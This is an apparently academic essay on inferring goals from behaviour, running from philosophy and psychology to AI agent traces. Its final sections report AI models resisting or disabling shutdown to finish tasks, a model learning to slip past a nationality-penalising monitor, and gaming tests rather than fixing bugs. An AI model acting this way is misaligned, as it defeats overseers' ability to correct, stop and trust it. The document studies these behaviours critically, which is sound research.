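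The system is assumed to act as if it had a *world model*, a set of equations that describe how each thing it deals with depends on the others and on unrecorded factors. It chooses whatever has the best expected result according to this model. The system is also assumed to be *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions in familiar circumstances are correct. In those circumstances, the observer can see how well each decision turns out.

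In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients fall into five groups of equal size, but nobody can see which group a patient belongs to. The hospital plans to use the AI for patients who also take another drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to the same level. Two of the groups are already at that level.

| Group | Already at the new level? | Does well with A? | Does well with B? |
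|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | No | No |

In familiar circumstances, B works for 60% of patients and A for 40%, so the AI prefers B. The new drug changes nothing for groups 1 and 4. But the AI has never seen the other three groups at the new blood pressure, and two world models that fit the table can predict different results for them. In one, A fails for all three groups and B works for two of them, so B works for 80% of all patients and A for 20%. In the other, A works for all three groups and B for none, so A works for 80% and B for 40%. An observer can't tell which model the AI has, so she doesn't know which treatment it will choose.

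The observer can still work out limits on the difference between the two success rates. Groups 1 and 4 contribute 40 percentage points to B's success rate and 20 to A's. If the other 60% of patients would all do well with A and none with B, B would be 40 points behind (80 − 40). If they would all do well with B and none with A, B would be 80 points ahead (100 − 20). Without any data, B could be anywhere from 100 points behind to 100 points ahead. The data narrow this range, but she still can't tell which treatment the AI thinks is better.

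She can rule out A if B's known successes outnumber A's known successes plus all the unknown cases. Suppose 90 of 100 patients are already at the new level, and 60 of them do well with B and 30 with A. Even if the other ten all did well with A and none with B, B would still have 60 successes to A's 40. Bellot and colleagues proved that this kind of comparison is exact when the observer knows which variables will change and what values they will take. If the comparison fails, two world models always exist that fit the data and lead to different choices.

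Observing a system that is grounded in several environments tightens the limits, because it leaves fewer unknown cases. Causal knowledge also helps, such as knowing that nothing hidden affects both blood pressure and recovery once a third, recorded factor is taken into account.

Weaker assumptions widen the limits. If the AI's beliefs about familiar circumstances can be off by up to 0.1 on a standard measure, B could be as much as 55 points behind or 88 ahead. If the observer knows that blood pressure will work differently but not how, she can't rule out any decision, however much data she has.

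The observer also had to know the AI's goal. Bellot and colleagues consider an AI that has learned its own idea of recovery. When the hospital counts a patient as doing well, the AI agrees at least 90% of the time. B could then be anywhere from 64 points behind to 82 points ahead. If the observer knows nothing about how the two ideas are related, the limits go back to 100 points either way. So she can learn about the AI's beliefs only to the extent that she already knows its goal.

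### The last apple

Economists met a similar problem when they tried to infer what people prefer from what they choose. This approach, called *revealed preference*, goes back to the American economist Paul Samuelson and assumes that people choose rationally. Mindermann and Armstrong think it is often an acceptable approximation, but point out that someone who fails to achieve a goal within reach may not have wanted to fail.

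One common test of rationality is that taking options away shouldn't change a person's choice, as long as the option he chose is still there. The economist Amartya Sen described a guest who fails this test out of politeness. The guest takes an apple when the fruit bowl is full, but takes nothing when only one apple is left. He could have taken an apple or nothing both times, so his choices seem to imply both that he prefers an apple to nothing and that he prefers nothing to an apple.

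An observer can keep her description of the options and conclude that he is inconsistent, or she can treat taking *the last apple* as a different option from taking *an apple*. Suppose an apple is worth 2 to him and being rude is worth −3. Taking one from a full bowl is then worth 2, taking the last one −1, and taking nothing 0, so his choices are consistent. The first explanation attributes his odd behaviour to his planner, and the second to his goals. Mindermann and Armstrong's observer faces the same choice.

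Most people would prefer the second explanation, and they can test it. If the guest is being polite, he should take the last apple when he is alone in the kitchen. If he doesn't, the observer can redescribe the option again, as taking the last apple *in someone else's house*. If she does this every time he surprises her, no choice he makes will count as irrational. She ends up with a reward function that gives him 1 for whatever he does and 0 for anything else. Together with the assumption that he is rational, this function forms one of the absurd pairs that took up so little space in a computer program. She has to stop redescribing his options at some point, but she can't determine that point from his choices.

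The observer's description of the guest's options also determines what she counts as his action. Anscombe would say that "not taking an apple" and "not taking the last apple" are two descriptions of one thing he did. Only the second hints at his reason. An observer who records just "apple" or "no apple" has excluded politeness as a possible reason before she starts looking for his goal, and will have to explain his restraint as a mistake.

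## Whether there is a definite goal, and whether the agent knows it

When a guest leaves the last apple in the bowl, an observer may wonder whether he is being polite or just inconsistent, assuming that one of these is true. Some philosophers doubt that there is always a fact about which it is, and some psychologists doubt that the guest himself would know.

### Two views of what it is to have a goal

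On the *realist* view, a goal is an inner state of the agent that causes its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *True Believers* (1981), wrote that realists think of a belief as something like a virus. A person either has the virus or doesn't, whatever his symptoms suggest, and in principle a doctor could find it inside him. A realist about goals thinks that if the woodcutter wants a warm kitchen, something in his brain represents a warm kitchen and makes him fetch his axe.

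On the *interpretivist* view, to have a goal is to behave in a way that the goal best explains. Dennett compared this to having style or talent. People can be right or wrong about who has talent, even though nobody expects to find it as an object inside the body.

Dennett's *intentional stance* is a method of explaining behaviour in which the observer treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. She starts by assuming perfect rationality and relaxes the assumption where she has to. Simpler things don't need this treatment. Knowing what an alarm clock is designed to do is enough to predict when it will ring, and everyday physics is enough to predict what will happen to a pot left on the stove. For people, Dennett thought, the intentional stance is the only practical method. He held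 that anything whose behaviour it predicts reliably and in enough detail really does have beliefs and desires, namely the ones in the most predictive interpretation.

Davidson reached a similar view by imagining an interpreter who knows nothing about a speaker's language or mind. The sentences the speaker accepts depend on both what he means and what he believes, so the interpreter can't work out either without assuming something about the other. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Davidson's solution was that the interpreter should follow a *principle of charity* and interpret the speaker so that his behaviour makes as much sense as possible.

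But Davidson also thought that desires and beliefs cause actions. In his example, someone intentionally adds sage to a stew if her desire to improve the taste and her belief that sage will do so cause her to add it. Dennett also refused to choose a side, calling belief perfectly objective but detectable only by someone using the intentional stance. The two views are therefore less opposed than they first appear, though they still differ on what determines which goal an agent has.

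### Looking for the goal in the brain

Suppose neuroscientists examine the woodcutter's brain and find no separate state that corresponds to wanting a warm kitchen. He still fetches wood when the box is low, complains of the cold, and stays indoors when someone delivers a load of logs. Most people would say that he wants a warm kitchen. If they are right, he can have the goal without the inner state that the realist was looking for.

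Dennett thought it beyond doubt that people's behaviour has a pattern that an observer can describe in terms of beliefs and desires. He distinguished this from the claim that a matching pattern in the brain, with a distinct state for each belief, produces the pattern in behaviour. The first claim could be true even if the second were false.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, cite research in which mice learned to track their progress through a task, apparently without needing to represent its goal. They also describe a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow and so finds cheese, although nothing inside it represents cheese. Whether this mouse wants cheese is debatable, and an experimenter could investigate by putting a lemon in the maze to see whether the mouse seeks that too.

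Their own experiment is less persuasive. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained another program to identify a network's task from its internal numbers. The program did no better than chance, and they concluded that goals are not directly encoded. But the failure may only show that this program used the wrong method, as they partly acknowledge, and sorting points into two groups barely counts as a goal.

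A realist can reply that a goal needn't be a separate state, and may involve many parts of the woodcutter's brain and different parts of his neighbour's. Dennett himself expected researchers to find some sort of language-like system in the brain. Small increases in what a system has to deal with can enormously increase its internal complexity, so a finite brain must have an economical way of representing things, and human language is our only model of one. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the realist more dependent on behaviour. If the goal could be any of many scattered arrangements, a neuroscientist has to know what the man does before she can tell which of them is his goal.

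### The same behaviour from a different machine

One objection to interpretivism is that it seems to attribute goals to too many things. Dennett noted that the lectern in his lecture room behaved exactly as if it wanted to stay at the centre of the civilised world. He answered that attributing this desire to the lectern doesn't help anyone predict its behaviour, since everybody already knew it would stay put.

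The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that Martians who could predict every particle in a human body would have no use for talk of goals, so people might have goals only in the eyes of less intelligent observers. Dennett replied that these Martians would miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares in General Motors with countless different movements of his fingers and voice, and the effect on the market will be the same. A Martian who predicted only the movements he made wouldn't know that the others would have had the same effect. Dennett held that people can choose whether to use the intentional stance, but that how well it works is an objective fact.

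Block raised a harder case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He argued that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, yet differ in the inner processing that makes behaviour intelligent. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to anything a person might say in a conversation of limited length, and looks up each answer. We can imagine a robot woodcutter that works the same way, looking up its movements for each situation in a table. This robot corresponds to the planner that ignores rewards in Mindermann and Armstrong's proof. An interpretivist seems forced to agree that the robot wants a full shed, whereas a realist can say that only the person who wrote the table wanted one.

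One reply is that nobody could build the table. If a person could say any of 1,000 things at each of 20 turns in a conversation, the machine would need about 10⁶⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. In practice, anything that behaves sensibly in a wide range of situations must be organised more cleverly, so good prediction is strong evidence about what is inside. But this doesn't answer Block, who needs only the possibility of such a machine. Hanoch Ben-Yami argued in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. It is hard to see how its behaviour could reveal this if it answers every question as an intelligent person would.

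Block's objection therefore seems to succeed against anyone who thinks that having a goal is only a matter of behaviour. It is weaker against an interpretivist who counts the agent's inner workings as part of what has to be explained. The forum post *Grokking the intentional stance* also gives a practical reason to include them, which is that an observer who wants to predict an agent in unfamiliar situations will want her interpretation to match the real causes of its behaviour as closely as possible.

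### When two goals explain the behaviour equally well

The woodcutter who collects both his pay and a sack of offcuts each day could be coming for either. A realist would say the observer doesn't know which. An interpretivist can agree, because the two explanations differ about what he would do if the company stopped paying him, even if it never does. One explanation may therefore fit him better, even though both fit his behaviour so far equally well.

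Realists and interpretivists disagree when no further behaviour, actual or hypothetical, would favour one account of an agent's goals over another. The smoker whom Steinhardt and Evans described may be such a case. A realist will say that he either values smoking or doesn't, and that someone who understood his brain could perhaps find out which. An interpretivist may say that there is nothing more to find out. Dennett wrote that two interpretations can be about equally good and better than any others. He expected this particularly where people contradict or deceive themselves, and compared it to trying to draw the wiring diagram of a partly melted amplifier. On this view, a doctor can't discover what the smoker really wants, but she can help him make up his mind.

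Some ties are harmless, such as those between reward functions that differ only in their units. Davidson compared certain rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and centigrade scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Another of his examples, closer to the problem of the last apple, is a woman who calls emeralds "blue". She may mean green and be right about emeralds, or mean blue and be wrong about them. Davidson thought that nothing in the world settles which, and that her interpreter need only choose one reading and stick to it. He concluded that there is more than one way to describe the facts about what she means, not that there are no such facts.

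The philosopher David Lewis was less willing to accept that two very different sets of beliefs and desires could tie as interpretations of an agent. If both met every requirement on a good interpretation, he thought, we hadn't yet found all the requirements. His view is of little help to an observer unless someone finds the missing ones.

The two views also differ over the woman opening her umbrella, who might want to get wet and always do the opposite of what she wants. For a realist, this could be true, however unlikely, and the observer has to assume that it isn't. An interpretivist can rule it out more directly, because Dennett's rule is to attribute the desires an agent ought to have, and an interpretation in which the woman always acts against her desires is a bad one. On this view, the normative assumptions that Mindermann and Armstrong described are part of what it means to have a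 goal, rather than guesses about a hidden fact.

Dennett thought the chance that a person could be interpreted in two radically different ways was practically negligible. He cited the computer scientist John McCarthy's comparison with codes, in which a longer message is less likely to be decipherable in two unrelated ways. This is reassuring if the interpreter assumes that people are roughly rational. If she drops that assumption, the theorem about planners applies, and a longer record of behaviour won't help her choose between interpretations.

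### Scoring a mouse in a maze

If having a goal means being predictable in terms of that goal, an observer should be able to measure how strongly an agent pursues it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure based on Dennett's idea. It compares how well two models predict an agent's choices. In the first model, the agent pursues a certain goal with a degree of consistency set by a parameter β. In the second, it chooses at random. The measure uses the value of β that makes the first model predict best.

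In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of squares with cheese at one end, equally often on the left or the right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best version of the goal model also predicts this with a probability of 0.8. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's choices, minus the same average for random choice:

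(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score reflects how unlikely the mouse's success or failure is to be an accident, not whether the mouse likes cheese. The highest possible score rises with the number of choices, because each choice gives the observer another chance to see evidence of a goal.

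The observer can also use the measure to search a range of possible goals for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a simulated grid where an agent had to get from one corner to another without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, the agent's score for its real goal fell, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares and so looked as if it wanted only those. An observer who trusted the best fit would have concluded that the agent's goal was narrower than it was.

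The measure also can't reliably separate final goals from intermediate ones. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if an agent's choices affect a later result only through some earlier state, the agent scores at least as high for the earlier state as for the later result. A mouse that must reach a certain square to eat cheese will therefore score at least as high for reaching the square as for eating the cheese. This helps an observer detect that an agent has some goal without waiting for the final result, but she can't use the score to determine why the mouse is heading for the square.

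Rajcic and Søgaard object that no such measure can be objective. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse searching for it looks the same as one wandering about. MacDermott and colleagues had proved that an agent always scores 0 for a goal it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviour counts as equally directed at the cheese. This doesn't seem a serious problem, because MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as evidence of a goal and warn that an agent may have a goal without showing evidence of it.

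The objection about how finely to describe a goal is better. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece or any piece, and may want to eat it now or just to have it. Someone has to list these possibilities before anyone can score them. Adding a second mouse makes this harder. If the first mouse moves away from the cheese, the second has to judge whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, which depends on what the first expects the second to do. Rajcic and Søgaard note that the calculations for such cases grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They conclude that a score describes how well a system fits the model chosen for it, and they recommend watching how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations instead.

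Their conclusion is right about the choice of model, but how well a model fits isn't a matter of opinion. Once an observer has specified the maze, the options and the goal, anyone who does the calculation for the first mouse will get 0.19. But the observer can specify them badly. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score for the goal of making exactly those movements, so the guest whose only wish is to do whatever he does would score very well.

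### What agents know without watching themselves

Schutz's observer could ask the woodcutter what he was doing, assuming that he would know. Anscombe thought he would know without having to watch himself. She introduced the idea with people's knowledge of some of their own movements. For example, someone with his eyes shut can usually tell that he has just bent his knee, without inferring it from anything.

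In a thesis on this part of Anscombe's work, Xu distinguishes three claims: that a person who is intentionally doing something knows he is doing it, that he knows it without observation, and that his knowledge is *practical*. Anscombe explained the last claim by comparing a shopper's list with the list made by a detective who follows him round the shop. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, he corrects the list, whereas the shopper changes what is in the basket to match his. An agent's knowledge of what he is doing is like the shopper's list. If the woodcutter says he is filling his shed and finds he has been stacking the logs outside it, he will move the logs.

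Davidson gave a well-known counterexample to the claim that an agent must know what he is intentionally doing. A man writes with carbon paper, pressing hard to make ten copies at once, and he doesn't know whether the tenth is coming through. If it is, he is making ten copies intentionally without knowing that he is. *Practical Knowledge*, a chapter on the later sections of Anscombe's book, also concludes that an agent doesn't strictly have to know what he is doing in order to do it. The weaker claim that people normally know what they are *trying* to do still holds, and it is the one that matters for questions about goals.

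Anscombe also thought that observers can judge intentions better than philosophers tend to suppose, because simply saying what a man is doing has a good chance of saying something true about what he intends. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* objects that this doesn't do much to explain what intentions are, but it does limit how sceptical an observer should be. Someone crossing the road usually wants to get to the other side, and a man splitting logs nearly always means to split them, though there is more serious doubt about what he wants the logs for.

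Anscombe allowed that people also know some causes without observation. A man who jumps at a loud bang can say what made him jump. If his leg jerks as he is falling asleep, however, he knows without observation that it moved, but not why. So even on Anscombe's account, people can know what their bodies are doing without knowing the cause.

### Reasons for choices people didn't make

Psychologists have found that people are often wrong about the causes of their own behaviour, even when they feel sure of them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people may be unaware of something that influenced them, of their own response to it, or of the connection between the two. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by at a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. The pair on the far left was chosen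 by 12% of them, and the pair on the far right by 40%. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned the position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain their responses, they rely on general ideas about what would plausibly cause them, much as an outsider would. Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. When the critics reanalysed a related experiment, they found clear evidence that people had some access to what had influenced them. They suggested asking when people have this access, rather than whether they have it. That seems sensible, since someone who leaves a room because of a fire alarm is unlikely to be wrong about why they left.

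Researchers in Sweden got people to explain choices they hadn't made (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005, *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*). They showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion* reports that a separate group had judged the women in a pair equally attractive. On three trials, the researcher used a conjuring trick with hidden cards to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

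Hall and Johansson (2009) report that people didn't notice the swap in 75% of such trials. Many explained the choice anyway. One participant said they liked earrings, although the woman they had originally chosen wasn't wearing any. The British Psychological Society reports that the reasons people gave after a swap did not differ in emotion, detail or confidence from those they gave for their real choices.

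The participants may have noticed the swap and been too polite to mention it. Johansson said that interviews afterwards ruled this out, but interviews also rely on asking people why they did something. It also matters that the choice was between two similar strangers and had no consequences. Hall (2010) and his colleagues tried swapping jams and teas in a supermarket, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than half. This makes similarity a less convincing explanation, but the experiment wasn't an independent replication, because it came from the same laboratory, and few people care deeply about which jam they choose. Futility Closet's *Choice Blindness* (2021) quotes the original researchers' caution that people can form "very specific and detailed prior intentions".

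*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents these experiments as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work. Both mainly test whether people know what *caused* a choice. The shoppers knew they were picking the best stockings and were wrong only about what made one pair seem best. The people shown photographs likewise knew they were choosing the more attractive face. The swaps also test whether people remember, a few seconds later, which face they chose. That is knowledge of a finished act, whereas Anscombe was writing about what people know while they act. Neither experiment gives much reason to doubt a woodcutter who says, while he is chopping, that he is filling his shed.

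His answer about a more distant goal is less secure. Suppose a man visits his rich aunt every Sunday and says that he goes to keep her company. He knows that he is visiting her, and that keeping her company and inheriting her house would both be good reasons to go. But he may not know which reason makes him go. On the realist's view, his goal is whatever inner state causes the visits, so if he is mistaken about the cause, he is also mistaken about his goal. The interpretivist would look at whether he kept visiting after learning that she had changed her will and he would no longer inherit the house.

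## Reading the aims of AI agents from their outputs and traces

People usually act without recording their thoughts, but many AI agents leave what looks like such a record. Most current agents run on a language model, a program trained to continue text, with access to tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A *tool call* is a request to use one of these tools. An agent's *trace* is the record of its messages, any reasoning it wrote before acting, and its tool calls and their results.

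An observer with a trace still has to divide it into actions. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this at several levels. It splits the trace into turns, each containing an observation, a thought and an action. It then marks shorter passages within each turn, labels each passage as one of ten kinds of action, such as planning, retrieving or evaluating, and groups the turns into longer sessions. Two people who applied these labels to 20 sentences about agents' behaviour scored 0.87 for agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the labels only describe kinds of activity. An agent that plans, retrieves and evaluates could be fixing a bug or booking a holiday, so the observer still has to infer its goal.

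### One bug fix, four possible units

Suppose the owner of an online shop tells an agent that the basket shows the wrong total. The agent's trace has five turns:

1. It searches the code and opens the file that adds up the prices.
2. It writes that the loop may be stopping too early, and runs the shop's 12 tests. One fails, because three items at £4 come to £8.
3. It changes the loop to include the last item.
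4. It runs the tests again, and they all pass.
5. It tells the owner that the total is now right.

| Action unit | What it includes | Aim an observer might infer |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call | Opening the file | To read the file |
| A turn | Suspecting the loop and running the tests | To find out why the total is wrong |
| The whole task | All five turns | To correct the total, or to make the tests pass |
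| The joint work of several agents | This repair, a second agent's new payment page and a third agent's checks | To get the shop ready for a sale |

Each aim is a step towards the next, as when a woodcutter splits a log to fill the shed for winter. Unlike a film of the woodcutter, a trace comes with boundaries, because the software records when each tool call starts and ends. These boundaries may not match the steps of the agent's plan. For example, if a tool shows only 100 lines at a time, the agent needs three calls to read a 250-line file, even though reading the file is a single step in its plan.

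A single turn can mislead an observer too. In a real coding trace that Gao and colleagues discuss, the agent confirms a bug at turn 4, tries a different approach at turn 6 and finds the cause at turn 9. Someone who read only turn 6 wouldn't know whether the agent had changed its goal or just its method.

An observer who takes the shop agent's whole task as the unit still has to choose between two aims. Because the tests are correct, the agent could have repaired the loop either to get the total right or only to pass the tests. If it had instead made the program return £12 whenever someone buys three £4 items, the tests would still pass but the total would be wrong for most other baskets, which would be good evidence that it was aiming at the tests.

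### A coin at the end of every level

In an experiment published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. They rewarded the program for collecting the coin, which during training was always at the far right-hand end of the level. Its behaviour in training therefore fitted two goals, getting the coin and getting to the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often ran past it and carried on to the end.

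The program could still jump over obstacles in the new levels, so it hadn't simply stopped working. More recordings of the old levels wouldn't have helped an observer predict what it would do in the new ones. The new behaviour might not have been aimed at getting to the end, since a program that just kept moving right would have done much the same.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for distractions of this kind in an agent given its goal in words. They gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square. In some grids it first had to collect a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. They then removed the door, which left the key useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its moves off the best route were towards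 the key.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the agent is still somewhat drawn to keys when they no longer help it reach the goal. The attraction was fairly weak, since the agent reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs. It was more obvious in grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, where the agent collected the key in 67% of runs.

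Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should test AI agents by changing their surroundings and seeing how they respond, as well as by scoring results. They compare two negotiators who get the same discount, one by finding shared values and the other by making threats. They also cite work on simulated walking robots, in which a simple program that ignored its sensors did about as well on standard tests as programs trained to use them. When the researchers made the sensors unreliable, the trained programs got much worse, while the simple one kept walking.

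### Looking for the goal inside the model

An agent that moves away from the goal square may not be trying to reach it, or may be wrong about where the square is. Arghal and colleagues tried to tell which by examining the numbers inside the agent's model as it processed the grid. They trained a small program, called a *probe*, to work out from these numbers what the model represented as being on each square.

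The best type of probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. On average, it placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions, even in the largest grids. The researchers treated the map decoded by the probe as what the agent believed, and calculated the best moves on it. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. These moves could have come from an agent that was trying to reach the goal but was mistaken about where things were.

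That figure probably makes the explanation look somewhat better than it is. There are only four possible moves, and often more than one is right, so a move that is wrong on the real grid has a fair chance of being right on an inaccurate map. Overall, the decoded map explained the agent's moves less well than the real grid did. In the smallest grids, 97% of moves were right on the real grid and 90% on the decoded one. Explanations improved when the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the agent and the goal, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as right.

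An observer's findings also depend on when she examines the model. After the model had written out its reasoning, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, while another probe's accuracy at identifying the next move rose from about 42% to 66%. The model seems to have moved from representing its surroundings to choosing a step. An observer who examined it only at the later stage would find less evidence of where it was heading.

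The researchers also couldn't establish that the agent used the map they had decoded. Altering the numbers in a single layer of the model didn't change its moves; only altering every layer at once did. The map represents where the goal square is, not whether the agent is trying to reach it. A model told to keep away from that square would presumably need a similar map.

### Recovering goals that researchers assigned

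Researchers usually can't check an inferred goal against the agent's actual goal. Starace and Soule (2026), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, dealt with this by assigning the goals themselves. They prompted the language model Llama 3.1-8B to play characters who met guards, merchants and officials in a grid world. Each of the 36 character profiles paired one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) with one of nine belief systems from the game Dungeons & Dragons. These belief systems combine good, neutral or evil with lawful, neutral or chaotic.

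The model played 17,400 episodes, and the researchers kept 10,338 after filtering. They used some of these to train programs to infer the profiles, and tested the programs on others. The programs identified the motivation in 98–100% of cases. The best one identified the belief system in only 34%, which was still three times the rate expected by chance.

Starace and Soule attribute the difference to how many profiles lead to the same behaviour. A character who keeps choosing treasure probably wants wealth, but one who helps a stranger may be kind, may see helping as a duty or may be following a rule. Chaotic Evil characters were the easiest to recognise, at 59%, and Lawful Neutral ones the hardest, at 23%. The program tended to answer "True Neutral" in doubtful cases, and its "True Neutral" answers were right only 23% of the time.

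The result for motivations is impressive, but the task was easier than inferring a real agent's goals. The programs had to choose between only four motivations. The researchers designed the encounters to bring out the differences between profiles, and kept only episodes in which the character scored at least 0.7 out of 1 for behaving as its profile required. The programs could also use the characters' questions. One character asked what a sceptre was worth, a strong hint that it wanted wealth.

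The labels weren't always convincing. When a prison warden offered a Chaotic Evil character the chance to abuse prisoners, the character reported him to the authorities. It explained that the prisoners' sobs sounded urgent, which suited its motivation of speed, and the action scored 0.9 for matching its profile. Starace and Soule think the model's safety training may explain why its evil characters often behaved well.

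All 36 characters were also the same model following instructions. If Llama had a goal of its own, such as doing what the prompt asked, every character would share it, so detecting it would not help a program trained to tell the characters apart. The experiment therefore measures how well behaviour reveals a role the model is playing, and provides less evidence about goals a model might have acquired in training.

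The programs also did much worse with characters played by other models. On three other models, without retraining, accuracy fell to between 59% and 64% for motivations and between 11% and 22% for belief systems. With the largest model, a program labelled 99% of the episodes Lawful Good. A company that monitored its agents with such a program could therefore get useless answers after switching models, without any obvious sign of a fault.

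### When goals and beliefs are both uncertain

Starace and Soule knew what they had told their characters to want. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) consider how researchers without that knowledge could test a method of detecting when an AI system is deliberately misleading someone. The researchers need examples that they know are deceptive, and to find those they need to know what the system believed and what it was trying to achieve.

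An observer can often infer an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if she knows the other two. With an animal, she can usually assume that it wants food, safety or a mate, and infer its beliefs from what it does. Smith and colleagues argue that with a language model she is unsure of both its beliefs and its desires, so its actions alone are consistent with too many combinations of the two.

Smith and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of telling deception from a learned response with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to relieve itself, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to give its owner a false belief, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. One test is whether it gives up when the owner is plainly sceptical. A similar doubt arises over a model that researchers trained to summarise loan applications. They rewarded it for favouring certain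 nationalities while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality, and it learned to describe the other applicants more critically. Smith and colleagues think this was probably a reflex rather than a plan to fool the monitor, because the training was so narrow, but they say finding out would take further investigation.

The model's beliefs are hard to establish because a prompt can change them or give it a part to play. In one test, the prompt casts the model as a secret agent guarding documents after a security incident, and the president asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, said they were, and narrated its own posture and steady gaze as a novelist might. The test would count this as dishonest, but an author who writes a lying character isn't lying. When the researchers told Gemini to stop roleplaying after prompts like this one, it nearly always went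 back to describing itself as Gemini.

Gemini behaved differently when researchers told it that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect, which suggests that it wasn't only following instructions. The researchers also found it very hard to talk Gemini out of the idea that it was Qwen, and concluded that the prompt had probably changed its belief about itself. If so, Gemini was honestly mistaken when it said it was Qwen.

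In ordinary conversation, an observer has little besides a language model's words to go on. If a man says he has no money and then takes some from under the mattress, his action shows that he was lying. But when two of a model's statements contradict each other, the observer may have no good reason to treat either as its real belief. Smith and colleagues suggest that agents with tools may be easier to interpret, because their actions can conflict with their statements.

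It can still be useful to talk about a model's beliefs and goals. A programmer who decides that a model *thinks* he is using a different piece of software can correct the mistake in the prompt and expect better results. Smith and colleagues accept such explanations when they help predict behaviour. Their argument is strongest for short conversations that researchers set up to produce a lie, where "it was deceiving the president" and "it was writing a story" may predict the same reply.

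### Staying on or finishing the task

The same doubts affect some much-discussed experiments from 2025. Palisade Research gave language models maths problems and told them partway through that they were about to be shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism and kept working. Palisade later reported more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. Several of the models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the mechanism to keep working.

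It is natural to read this as self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, because the models had to finish the problems and also allow the shutdown, and might not know which came first. They made their own version of the experiment and ran it 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro under each set of conditions:

| What Gemini was told | Runs in which it complied |
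|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| To allow any shutdown | 84% |
| That allowing a shutdown came before everything else | 100% |
| The same, and that it would be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| To shut down after it had finished the problems | 100% |

The 7% makes Gemini look more resistant than it was. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if Gemini immediately took the step that would shut it down, so a run in which it tried to hand in its answers before taking that step counted as non-compliant. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs with the clearest instructions.

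In Palisade's experiments, clearer instructions reduced the resistance, but some OpenAI models still often disabled the shutdown mechanism even when told to prioritize shutdown over any other instruction. When the DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's wording in their own version of the experiment, it worked less well than theirs. Palisade also found that models were less likely to obey the instruction in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than in the user's message. Because the results depended so much on the wording and position of an instruction, these experiments provide little evidence of how strong a model's goals are.

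The last row of the table is the best evidence against self-preservation as a goal in itself. Once the problems were finished, staying on served no further purpose, and Gemini didn't resist shutdown. The rows about priority are weaker evidence, since a model could value its survival but value obedience more. Palisade also attributes the resistance to unfinished tasks, so the two groups largely agree that staying on was a means of finishing them.

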